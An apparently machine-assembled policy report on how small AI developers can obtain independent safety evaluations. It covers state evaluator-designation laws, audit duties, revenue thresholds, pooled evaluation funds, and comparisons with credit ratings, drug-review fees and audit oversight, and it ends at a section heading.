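Anthropic has far more security staff than any start-up, yet it failed to notice an open connection for months. A developer with 60 employees may have nobody free to inspect an evaluator's systems. It could hire an independent security engineer for two days, at a cost of €3,000 at the same daily rate, or about 3 percent of the fee for one risk. But the evaluator has to give that engineer access, and it has less reason to do so for a client that buys one test than for a client like Meta.

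A small client also finds it harder to learn about an evaluator's past mistakes. When The Record asked Irregular in August whether the fault had affected other clients, the company declined to say. OpenAI plans to discuss safer testing with other laboratories, independent evaluators and national institutes, but start-ups may not be invited. A small client should ask the evaluator about past incidents and make the answer part of the contract, so that it can cancel if the answer turns out to be false.

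A small developer that saves money by using an evaluator's existing tests may also inherit any faults in them. Irregular's tests caused trouble for four large developers within a few months.

An interrupted test could also delay a small firm's release. If its evaluator suspends all hacking tests after an incident elsewhere, the firm may have no other specialist to turn to. It is unclear whether the Code's exemption for a failed search also covers a firm whose evaluator stops halfway. The contract should give the firm prompt notice of any suspension and the right to leave without paying for unfinished work, so it can start another four-week search.

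## American laws that license or require outside evaluators

In 2026 California, Connecticut and Illinois passed laws on outside evaluation of AI. California and Connecticut will approve evaluators, but neither state requires developers to use them. Illinois requires the largest developers to hire an auditor every year, but no authority approves the auditors. None of these laws requires a small developer to pay for an evaluation.

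The California and Connecticut laws use the term "independent verification organisation" (IVO) for a private body that the state recognises as fit to assess AI.

| Law | Who is covered | Who approves the evaluator | What a developer gains | Main date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Evaluators that want IVO status | Government Operations Agency | An audit counts as relevant evidence in court | Agency's criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
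| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells certain AI audits | Government Operations Agency, through a register | A public list of auditors | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Up to five IVOs, and companies that volunteer | Department of Consumer Protection | "Evidentiary support" in civil cases | Signed 2 June 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the largest models with over $500 million in revenue | Nobody | Compliance with the law | Annual audits from 1 January 2028 |

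### California's designation and register

The governor of California signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its application requirements, its criteria for IVOs and its procedures for suspending them. The first IVOs may appear later, because this deadline applies only to the agency. Kalkar and colleagues instead describe 2028 as the deadline for evaluators to obtain the designation. The act expressly lets developers operate in California without an IVO.

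An IVO may accept payment from the developer at "reasonable market rates", provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. It must not depend on the developer for its operations or management. The EU's Code also rules out financial dependence, whereas California has the agency consider whether an evaluator manages its financial relationships well enough to protect its judgement. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer might therefore qualify in California but not under the Code.

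It is unclear whether an organisation that only tests models can become an IVO. The act defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and its definition of an audit covers the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. But under another clause, IVOs don't have to check legal compliance to register. An earlier version, summarised in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*, also counted assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as audits. Lawmakers removed that wording, so a specialist such as SecureBio has to wait for the agency's criteria to find out whether it can apply.

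AB 1405, signed on the same day, sets up a register of AI auditors. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Auditors pay an annual fee, print their registration number on their advertising, and sign a statement with each report that they followed the act. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules because a state board already supervises them.

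Registration shows that an auditor has accepted these rules, but it is little evidence of skill. Lawmakers also relaxed the rules on changing jobs. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a client within 12 months of an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are taking part in the audit. A 12-month ban would have been hard on evaluators, who move among the same few employers, but without one, auditors may be lenient with a company they hope to join soon after the audit.

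The register could be expensive for small evaluators. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If fees had to cover all of that, 500 auditors would each pay $10,000 to $20,000 a year, and 50 auditors would each pay $100,000 to $200,000. Evaluators would pass at least some of the cost on to their clients.

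### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut created its IVO pilot in an act that mostly concerns other matters, including licences for engineers and plumbers. The governor signed it on 2 June 2026 (LegiScan, *CT HB05222*, 2026). According to the official summary by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organisations, and a policy institute must evaluate the pilot and make recommendations.

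In the pilot, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, independent verification organizations (IVOs) will check AI systems against the state's risk standards. Companies that pass can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Because the pilot covers systems, it suits a start-up that sells hiring software better than one that trains a general-purpose model.

The department has plenty of experience running licensing schemes, but it will probably need outside help to judge whether an applicant can test AI. The limit of five IVOs means it could examine each one's work closely, but a small company might find only one with the right expertise and have no second quote to compare.

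### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of developers of the most capable AI models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies to a "large frontier developer", which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines as one that has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The developer must retain an auditor every year from 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies.

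The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have expertise in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer chooses the auditor without state approval. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the work, but can require the auditor to read it on the premises and take no copies.

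The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the act's safety and transparency rules. The main rule is to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that sets out how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The auditor doesn't have to test a model. Charnock and colleagues point out that the framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess those risks. However, the act doesn't set an amount of outside testing, so a developer can pass the audit with very little of it if that is all its framework promises.

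Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must name the people involved, explain the methods, disclose conflicts of interest and describe any material breaches. Anyone can therefore learn who audited a large developer in Illinois, whereas the EU's Code lets providers keep their evaluators' names from the public.

### Proposals in Congress

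Two federal proposals would combine licensed evaluators with compulsory assessments. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would require audits twice a year by IVOs licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would also override some state laws on AI and protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. With that protection, an evaluator might accept a start-up that can't promise to cover the evaluator's legal costs, but people harmed by a careless evaluation would lose a way to claim compensation.

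The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months. The Department of Commerce would license the evaluators.

Neither proposal had become law when Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the field in October 2026. The first was still a discussion draft, and the second will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If Congress passes a law with equivalent audits, Illinois could let developers comply with that law instead of its own.

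### How a state designates an evaluator

A small developer that can't judge an evaluator's skill could hire any designated IVO and rely on the state's check. The value of that check depends on what the state asks for and whether it ever revokes a designation.

An applicant under SB 813 must first show that it is competent by submitting its qualifications, with documents that let the agency verify them. Without a recognised certificate, officials will have to judge people's experience case by case. Kalkar and colleagues suggest independent proficiency tests, which forensic laboratories already use. Some of these tests are hidden in routine work so that examiners behave as they normally would. A test for AI evaluators could check whether they find a dangerous ability that the organisers already know a model has.

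Kalkar and colleagues would also limit each designation to a category of work. An IVO approved to evaluate AI tutors for schools, for example, couldn't use that approval to test hacking skills. An IVO without all the expertise it needed could bring in specialists, as long as it stayed accountable for the result. SB 813 doesn't mention categories, though the agency could include them in its criteria.

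The applicant then has to show that it is independent and can manage conflicts of interest. Kalkar and colleagues would go further than the California act. Like Brundage and colleagues, they would separate evaluation from consulting, so an IVO couldn't sell repair work or advice to the companies it evaluates. A start-up would then have the inconvenience of paying a second specialist to fix any problems the IVO found.

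Applicants in California also list the benchmarks, metrics and procedures they propose to use. This lets the agency see what an evaluator does, but a well-documented test can still measure the wrong thing. American nuclear regulators ask for stronger evidence in their guidance, where they ask companies to compare computer models of reactors with experimental data. Hardly any AI safety tests have been checked in this way.

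After designating an IVO, the agency has to keep checking it. IVOs in California must report once a year on their standards, methods and any relevant changes in governance or funding. The act doesn't require them to list incidents, so an evaluator might not have to report a fault like Irregular's open internet connection. Kalkar and colleagues recommend inspecting actual evaluations, some chosen at random and others because the stakes were high or someone had made a credible complaint.

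The last step is revocation. California's agency must consider six grounds for suspending or ending a designation, including false statements, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. The agency might hesitate to use this power if a field had only three IVOs, because every client of the suspended one would have to find another. Smaller penalties would make it easier to act. Kalkar and colleagues propose a deadline for minor corrections, requiring the IVO to redo work at its own expense, and a pause in new assignments for serious or repeated failures. A bill in Ohio would also allow the state to revoke a licence if the evaluator's methods became obsolete.

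### Tightening the rules in stages

If a state demanded validated methods now, it would probably have nobody to designate. Kalkar and colleagues therefore argue that it should start by requiring technical expertise, knowledge of the field being tested, and documented quality management, all of which officials can already verify. It would require particular methods only after researchers had shown that they work. Until then, IVOs would have to say when no reliable method exists for a question, and "insufficient evidence" would be an acceptable conclusion.

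Kalkar and colleagues also want paperwork to match the size of the evaluator. A small IVO could show its quality management with detailed protocols and declarations of conflicts of interest, and wouldn't need a compliance department. If a compliance officer costs €100,000 a year, hiring one adds about €154 to the cost of each day of work for a team of five that sells 650 days, or 10 percent of the €1,500 rate assumed earlier. For a company with 100 evaluators, it adds less than €8. The lighter rule would save a developer about €37,000 on a 240-day evaluation by the small team, if the team passed on the whole saving.

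Several of the paper's authors work for evaluation organisations, which would benefit from light paperwork and early designation. The argument is still good, because the alternative would leave small developers with no official guidance until the science matures, which could take many years.

But a designation that is easy to get can mislead the people who rely on it. A customer who sees that a state-approved organisation evaluated a model may assume that the organisation's tests can predict real danger. California's agency must publish a statement that its criteria aren't an endorsement of any AI system, but few customers will look for it. The first IVOs may also resist stricter rules that would force them to replace their tests.

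Expiry dates would help with both problems. If a designation lasted two years, the agency could apply stricter criteria at each renewal without proving that an IVO had done anything wrong. An early draft of SB 813 limited designations to three years, but the final act sets no term. It requires the agency to review its criteria regularly, so officials might still be able to introduce renewals themselves.

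### Whether size is a fair measure of risk

Under the Illinois revenue test, some developers of very large models have no duty to hire an auditor. A final training run at ten times the EU's compute threshold would cost roughly ten times as much, or about $140 million at the prices used earlier. A start-up with almost no revenue could pay for this with investors' money.

Such a company must still publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and may not mislead people about catastrophic risks. But it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or the results of any risk assessment, so outsiders may learn about a danger only after an incident.

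Developers whose models took fewer than 10^26 operations, such as Mistral with its Large 2, fall outside even these rules.

The main argument for a revenue test is that an audit would cost smaller developers a larger share of their revenue. If an Illinois audit costs about as much as the level 1 audit described by Brundage and colleagues, $300,000 to $600,000, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend at most 0.12 percent of it on the audit, while one with $20 million would spend 1.5 to 3 percent. A rule without an exemption could therefore reduce competition and leave the public dependent on fewer developers.

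Revenue also gives a rough indication of how many people use a company's models, since a company with few customers usually has little revenue. A model with 100 million users has more chances to cause harm than one with 10,000. Smaller developers tend to trail the leading ones, so the dangers of their models may already be known from older models. Since evaluators are scarce, it makes sense to send them first to the companies most likely to produce new dangers. Officials can also easily check revenue, whereas a model's abilities are often in dispute.

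The opposing argument is based on the harm a model could contribute to. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk partly by its result, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A small developer's model could contribute to such an incident as easily as a large developer's model with the same abilities. A person who wants to make a pathogen needs only one capable model, so the number of other users doesn't matter much.

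A small developer may be riskier than a large one. It probably has fewer people to test the model and protect its weights, and it has less to lose in a lawsuit. If it publishes the weights, millions of people could use the model without adding to the developer's revenue.

Revenue indicates how much a company can pay for an audit, but it is a poor measure of what the company's model can do. Proportionality supports an exemption, but not necessarily one as high as $500 million. If an audit should cost no more than 1 percent of revenue, a developer with $60 million in revenue could afford even a $600,000 audit. The concern about harm doesn't justify a full audit of every start-up, but Illinois could require exempt developers to have an outside evaluator screen their largest models. At the ten person-days per risk assumed earlier, screening for four risks would cost about €60,000, and only a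 worrying result would lead to more work.

Illinois bases its threshold on the previous calendar year's revenue, so a developer that first passed $500 million in June 2028 would qualify in January 2029 and have to retain an auditor from April. A model released on the day the developer passed that figure could be in use for nearly ten months before the auditor requirement took effect. Illinois counts the revenue of affiliates only where one company controls the other or both have the same owner. A start-up that sells a 30 percent stake to a technology giant could therefore stay below the Illinois threshold, even though it would have to count part of the giant's staff and finances in the EU.

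According to Skadden, New York adds a third test, that the computing must have cost more than $100 million. On the earlier assumptions, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, so its cost would fall below New York's limit once the rental price dropped under about $1.44 per chip-hour. The resulting model would still count as a frontier model in Illinois.

Kalkar and colleagues would rather decide case by case which systems need independent verification. Their criteria include how severe and reversible the harm could be, how independently the system acts, and how vulnerable the affected people are. In their example, a model drafts emails and screens job applicants, and only the screening may need independent verification. This approach works well for harms that depend on where a company uses the model, but less well for weapons or hacking, because a criminal chooses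 the use and won't ask for verification.

### What a legal benefit is worth

California and Connecticut aim to encourage voluntary evaluation by helping evaluated developers defend against lawsuits. A person harmed by an AI product would typically have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The developer could answer that an independent expert had examined the product and found it acceptable.

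The first versions of SB 813 offered developers much more protection in court than the final act does. Under a version described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), certification created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person would have had to disprove. Lawmakers had dropped the presumption by January 2026. Under the final act, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", and only if it followed a standard identified under the act. A developer could probably have shown the court an independent audit without any new law.

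A small developer can estimate what the protection is worth. Suppose it has €10 million in assets, would lose all of it if it lost a major lawsuit, and has a 50 percent chance of losing. An evaluation that reduces that chance to 40 percent saves the developer an expected €1 million if it is sued. An evaluation of one risk costs about €90,000, so it pays for itself only if the chance of a lawsuit is above 9 percent a year. If a strong presumption cut the chance of losing to 10 percent, that threshold would fall to 2.25 percent. For an evaluation of four risks at €360,000, the thresholds are 36 percent and 9 percent.

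| Chance of losing after an evaluation | Break-even chance of a lawsuit, one risk | Break-even chance of a lawsuit, four risks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent (weak benefit) | 9 percent | 36 percent |
| 10 percent (strong presumption) | 2.25 percent | 9 percent |

Few small model developers are likely to face a ruinous lawsuit that often. The calculation leaves out legal fees and lower insurance premiums, which would make an evaluation more attractive. But it also leaves out the chance that the evaluator finds a fault. If the model is released anyway, an injured person's lawyer can use the report against the developer. A developer with doubts about its model may therefore avoid an evaluation, and the companies that volunteer will tend to be those that expect to pass.

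A stronger legal benefit would attract more small firms, but it would also make a bad evaluation more harmful. Under SB 813, the developer chooses and pays the IVO. If a certificate protected the developer from most claims, it would have a reason to choose the most lenient IVO, and people injured because of the evaluator's mistakes would usually go uncompensated. A state that wanted to bring back the presumption would first need much better evidence that designated evaluators can find dangerous faults.

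Legal protection is more likely to encourage small developers to buy evaluations when their products attract frequent, moderate claims, as hiring and lending software does. A start-up selling such software may expect a complaint every few years, and evaluating a single product can be fairly cheap. For the rare disasters that the EU's Code and the Illinois act are meant to prevent, even a strong presumption would give a small firm little reason to buy an evaluation, because the firm can lose no more than it is worth.

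## Plans for a common fund to pay evaluators

A common fund would collect money from many AI developers and use it to hire evaluators, so that no developer chose or paid its own. Its supporters mainly want to make evaluators more independent, but the price may matter more to a small developer. If contributions followed revenue, a firm with €20 million in sales might pay about €9,100 a year, compared with the €360,000 estimated earlier for evaluating a single release.

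### Why it matters who pays

A developer that can choose its evaluator has a reason to pick the one most likely to clear its model. The evaluator can please the developer without lying, for example by trying to draw out a dangerous ability for one week instead of three, or by describing a borderline score as reassuring.

The temptation grows with the size of the client. A developer that buys two full evaluations a year at €360,000 each pays an evaluator €3.6 million over five years, while a start-up that buys one every two years pays about €900,000.

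### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold investors a share of the repayments. Many investors relied on the grade instead of examining the loans. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that didn't get the top grade, AAA, from one agency could go to another.

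This practice, called rating shopping, inflates grades even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies judge a risky bundle independently, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly giving it AAA. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent, and the bank publishes only that grade. According to Lloyd Blankfein, then head of the bank Goldman Sachs, 12 companies in the world had a AAA rating in January 2008, compared with 64,000 bundled products.

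Jerome Fons, a former managing director at the rating agency Moody's, blamed much of the failure on payment by issuers and on rating shopping, in testimony reported in WatersTechnology's *'Issuer-Pays' Rating Model Draws Fire*. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, found that agencies gave better ratings to the issuers that brought them the most business, even after allowing for many differences in credit risk. The effect was strongest just before the crisis and for products backed by the worst loans.

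Another study, by professors at three American universities, compared types of debt over 30 years and found that Moody's was more lenient with the types that earned it more money, according to Fortune's *Report accuses Moody's of ratings bias* (2011). No country with an A rating defaulted in that period, but 1.8 percent of A-rated corporate bonds did, according to InvestmentNews' *Credit raters favor companies that pay them the most* (2011). This evidence is weaker than Efing and Hau's, because some kinds of debt are harder to judge than others. Efing and Hau compared issuers of similar products, which makes payment a more likely explanation for their results.

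Inflated credit ratings had causes other than payment by issuers. Rajgopal, an accounting researcher at Emory University, points to Moody's stock-market listing. Former employees said that revenue came to matter more than analysis after the company listed. Changing who pays doesn't always help either. Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors wanted those bonds but had to hold more capital against poorly rated ones, so they also benefited from generous grades. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that rating shopping inflated grades but argues that ending payment by issuers would not by itself make them accurate.

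Small AI developers have a particular reason to worry about this history. Efing and Hau concluded that favours to the largest clients distorted competition and helped big issuers grow. If AI evaluators behaved the same way, they would give large laboratories the benefit of the doubt but not start-ups. A start-up also couldn't afford to shop around, since each extra opinion on a release would cost another €360,000.

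### A fund started by the industry

In July 2025 Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum would gather the first members and provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from companies and civil society. This arrangement would reduce the risk that rivals break competition law by pooling their money.

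Each leading company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that the top companies each spend $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compare this with the average audit fee of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Philanthropists could add to the fund.

To qualify, assessors would need a record of attacking models to find weaknesses, good internal security and approved methods. The fund would move an assessor to a different company after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face penalties. In the longer term, Koivula and Tlaie want accredited assessors, clear liability for harm, and insurers that charge less for evaluated models.

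A small developer would probably pay very little under this formula. Most start-ups rent their chips, and rent normally counts as an operating cost, not capital spending. Even if the fund counted the rent, a $14 million training run would add only $7,000 to its contribution. But Koivula and Tlaie don't say whether the fund would test models from companies that contribute almost nothing. If it served only its main contributors, small developers would still have to buy their own evaluations, and the fund would compete with them for the same specialists.

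### A fund required by law

Kalkar and colleagues published a more detailed design in November 2026. Legislation would require companies to pay in advance, and a "fund administrator" would collect the money, assign evaluators and pay them. The administrator would sit within the body that designates evaluators but have separate governance, and companies and evaluators would have no role in running it. A public authority would approve the budget and fees, and an independent auditor would check the accounts every year.

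The administrator would divide the money among five accounts. Kalkar and colleagues don't set the shares, so the amounts below are only an example for a €10 million fund.

| Account | What it pays for | Illustrative amount |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | Evaluations and continued monitoring | €7 million |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests, incidents and second opinions | €1 million |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Reusable tests, training and proficiency checks | €1 million |
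| Public reporting | Summaries of findings across many evaluations | €0.3 million |
| Administration and oversight | Assignments, security, appeals and audits | €0.7 million |

The reserve would help keep evaluations independent because neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto a repeat test. The account for new entrants could also help small developers by increasing the number of evaluators.

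To bid for an evaluation, each interested evaluator would submit a plan stating the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence it needed. A committee whose members served fixed terms would reject technically weak or insecure plans before comparing prices. If several good bids remained, the committee could rotate the work or choose competitively. The developer could object if the evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but could not pick a replacement.

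The administrator would pay the evaluator after data collection, after delivery of evidence that others could inspect, and after the final report. Each payment would require that qualified people had followed the approved plan. The administrator wouldn't see the findings, and the evaluator wouldn't earn more for a favourable result or for finding extra faults.

The fee for a small firm is less clear. Kalkar and colleagues want fees to reflect the work each model requires, but also to follow a sliding scale that is fair to firms of different sizes. These aims conflict because testing a start-up's model takes about as much work as testing a large company's. If fees depended only on work, the start-up would pay close to €360,000. Basing them only on size would shift nearly all of that cost to larger firms.

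### The fee for America's audit overseer

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American public companies, and the audited companies pay for it. Its fee for 2026 totals $306.0 million, of which public companies pay $280.3 million and brokers and dealers pay the rest (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*).

The PCAOB splits the companies' part in proportion to their market value, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. If the paying companies were worth $60 trillion in total, one worth $1 billion would owe one sixty-thousandth of $280.3 million, or about $4,700. Ordinary companies worth $75 million or less pay nothing. When the fee began, just under two-thirds of companies owed $1,000 or less, and the largest 1,000 paid 87 percent of the total, according to Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley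 hit*.

The fee is also hard to avoid. Late payers owe 6 percent annual interest, and with few exceptions an auditor may not sign a clean opinion for a company whose fee is overdue. An AI fund could similarly bar evaluators from delivering a final report to a developer that hadn't paid.

The PCAOB collects money from thousands of firms in proportion to their size, but only to fund the supervision of auditors. American companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the PCAOB's example doesn't show that an authority can assign evaluators well.

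Market value would also be an awkward basis for an AI levy. A start-up with few sales can have a very high valuation, so it would pay more than under a revenue formula. If its shares don't trade, officials would have to rely on the price in its last funding round.

### Drug-review fees

American drug companies have paid for the review of their products since 1992. An application with clinical data costs $4,600,753 in the 2027 fiscal year, according to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) page *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. An application without clinical data costs half as much. The company doesn't choose its reviewer, because the FDA does the work itself.

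The FDA waives the fee for the first application from a business with fewer than 500 employees, including those of affiliates, and charges the normal fee afterwards (*I own a small pharmaceutical business*, FDA). It can also waive fees that would be a significant barrier to innovation, but according to the law firm WSGR, it generally refuses this to companies with more than $20 million in working capital. Many AI start-ups would exceed a similar limit soon after their first large investment.

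Small firms get a lasting discount on other FDA fees. For 2027, a small maker of generic drugs pays an annual fee of $192,729, a medium-sized one $770,916 and a large one $1,927,291, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* from RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. Small makers of medical devices pay a quarter of the full fee for most applications. A device maker qualifies for this rate if it and its affiliates have less than $100 million in gross receipts, and one with less than $30 million may pay nothing for its first major application, according to Lachman Consultants' *FDA Announces FY2027 MDUFA Fees* (2026).

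A lasting discount would suit AI developers better than a single waiver because they release models often. Suppose a start-up has two releases a year, and the full fee for each is €360,000. If only its first release were free, it would pay €360,000 in the first year and €720,000 in every later year. If it paid a tenth of the full fee, as small generic-drug makers do, it would pay €72,000 every year.

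The fees that drug companies pay cover only the review of the evidence, and the companies still have to run the clinical trials that produce it. Similarly, a fund that paid AI evaluators would leave the developer to pay for preparing the evaluators' access and probably for computing.

### The garment makers' sliding scale

The International Accord is an agreement between clothing brands and trade unions to make textile factories safer. The brands jointly fund its secretariat and country programmes. The fee table of the International Accord (2025) bases each brand's 2026 contribution on the value of the goods it buys from Bangladesh and Pakistan and the number of factories it uses there. The smallest brands pay $262 a year and the largest pay $57,750. The International Accord's *2023 Bangladesh CSSP Annual Signatory Fees Year 3* (2025) sets a separate charge of $400 to $84,000 for the Bangladesh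 programme.

These fees rise more slowly than purchases. A brand that buys $20 million of goods from up to ten factories pays $1,050 towards the main fee, while one that buys $2 billion pays 55 times as much for 100 times the goods. The upper limit makes membership more attractive to large brands, but it leaves smaller ones with a larger share of the cost than a proportional fee would. The number of factories is also a simple measure of the work each brand creates for the Accord, and an AI fund could use the number of major releases in the same way.

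### A worked levy

Suppose three developers must share the cost of a €10 million fund in proportion to their revenue. They earn €20 billion, €2 billion and €20 million a year, or €22.02 billion together. The smallest earns 0.0908 percent of the total and pays that share of the fund. The last column shows what happens if the largest developer stays out and the others still have to raise €10 million.

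| Annual revenue | All three join | Largest stays out |
|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €9.08 million | none |
| €2 billion | €908,000 | €9.90 million |
| €20 million | €9,100 | €99,000 |

If all three join, each pays about 0.045 percent of its revenue. The smallest saves about €351,000 on the evaluators' fees for one release. It still has to cover the €80,000 in the earlier budget for computing and its own engineers, unless the fund pays for those too.

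The example assumes that every developer must join and that the number of evaluations doesn't affect a developer's contribution. It also assumes a fund far larger than three developers need. If each released two models a year, evaluating all six for four risks would cost €2.16 million. A fund of €10 million could pay to evaluate 27 such releases if all the money went to evaluators, or 19 if core verification received €7 million.

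A fund of this size would suit the whole market better. The 120 single-risk evaluations a year estimated earlier would cost €10.8 million at €90,000 each. If 70 percent of the money went to core verification, the fund would need about €15.4 million. The smallest developer would then pay around €14,000, or less once other developers joined.

Nearly all of the saving comes from the larger firms. If ten start-ups with equal revenue formed their own fund and each released one model a year, the fund would need €3.6 million. Each start-up would pay €360,000, which is no less than it would pay to hire an evaluator directly, though the evaluators would be more independent.

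### Objections

**Large developers would be subsidising their competitors.** In the worked example, the largest firm pays 91 percent of the fund, though its models might need only a third of the work. It could reasonably object if the start-up had €1 billion from investors. Kalkar and colleagues reply that companies which create risks and profit from them should pay to have them checked. That justifies charging a developer for checks on its own models, but not on another's. A better argument is that a serious accident with a start-up's model could lead to restrictions on the whole industry, and 0.045 percent of revenue is a modest price for reducing that risk. The fund could also set contributions by revenue or money raised, whichever was higher.

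**A small firm might overuse evaluations that cost it almost nothing.** With four releases a year, the smallest developer would use €1.44 million of evaluators' time and pay €9,100. Charging it 10 percent of the price of each evaluation would discourage this. The firm would then pay €45,100 for one release and €153,100 for four. Similarly, the FDA discourages premature applications by refunding only 75 percent of the fee if a company withdraws before the agency accepts the application for filing. The administrator could also pay only for major releases and begin with cheap screening.

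**The committee could send the wrong specialist.** A developer usually knows its model better than a committee does, and might have chosen someone more suitable. Kalkar and colleagues' design would let the developer object if the evaluator lacked a necessary skill, but a firm without a safety team might not notice the gap, or might keep quiet to avoid delaying its release. A short deadline for deciding objections would help, as would keeping the second-best bidder on standby, though there may be no good substitute if only three teams in the world can test for a risk.

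Central assignment could also help small firms regardless of price, because an administrator could assign evaluators by release date and level of risk. A start-up then wouldn't lose its place when a famous model needed evaluation.

**The administrator could itself come under pressure.** Companies that pay most of the money will want influence over how the fund spends it, and governments may also interfere. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, must approve the PCAOB's budget every year, and the 2026 budget it approved was 9.4 percent smaller than the previous year's. The SEC's chairman said the support fee functions as a tax on public companies, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). Although the money comes from companies, automatic federal spending cuts hold back a further $20.6 million, as the SEC's *Order Approving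 Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) explains.

Drug fees are open to pressure too, because Congress has to renew them every five years and the FDA negotiates the terms with industry. In November 2025, according to records in its *PDUFA VIII*, the FDA proposed limiting the small-business waiver to applicants based in the United States. A summary by BIO (2026), a biotechnology trade association, lists that limit in the package for the next five years. An American AI fund could likewise deny fee waivers to foreign start-ups.

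The rules that Kalkar and colleagues propose, particularly the ban on company votes and the separation of payment from findings, would make interference harder. But a common fund would leave evaluators dependent on a single customer. An evaluator that angers one developer today can work for another, but if it angered the fund's administrator, it could lose nearly all its income. A law could reduce this danger by fixing the budget for several years and giving evaluators the right to appeal to someone outside the fund.

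A voluntary fund would depend on goodwill. Koivula and Tlaie find hope in the history of TÜV, the German inspection organisations. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. But a boiler explosion usually destroys its owner's property, while the worst harms from an AI model would mostly fall on people other than its developer.

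The International Accord shows that voluntary funding can last. By September 2026, 300 brands had signed, according to the International Accord (2026). *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord*, a report from IndustriALL, one of the unions, says that four brands, including Hugo Boss, said they wouldn't sign the renewed agreement for Pakistan. The Accord can survive such refusals because no brand pays more than a small part of its budget, but an AI fund that got 91 percent of its money from one company could not survive losing that company. If the largest developer in the worked example left, the second-largest developer's bill would rise from €908,000 to €9.9 million, and it would probably leave too.

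A closer comparison is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board's first six years, so it couldn't take the money back after an unwelcome decision. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies entirely on Meta for new money. A similar trust would protect AI evaluators for a few years, but they would know that they depended on its funders to renew it.

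### Adoption by December 2026

There is no public sign that any government or industry body had adopted such a fund by December 2026. Kalkar and colleagues list fund administrators among the bodies that either don't exist yet or have no mandate for this work. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund pools money from companies and philanthropists, but it pays for safety research and doesn't assign evaluators to developers' models.

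Current policy mostly lets developers choose their evaluators, both under the EU's Code and in Illinois. Kalkar and colleagues say the voluntary accord between leading AI companies and the Trump administration also endorses self-regulation.

A regulator could choose the evaluator instead of the developer without creating a fund. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an independent expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay. The same power over AI developers would prevent them from choosing a lenient evaluator, but a start-up would still have to pay the full cost.

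## What earlier audit duties did to small firms

Soder and Oueslati expect that a legal duty would create a market of evaluators and lower their prices. Illinois lawmakers exempted smaller developers, which is easiest to defend if the exemption reduces safety only slightly. AI is too new to test either claim, but lawmakers have already required outside checks on company accounts, medical devices and online platforms. Evaluators did appear in those fields, though either slowly or with shallow methods. The evidence on exemptions is mixed, and it comes from a field where a small firm can do only limited damage.

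### Company accounts

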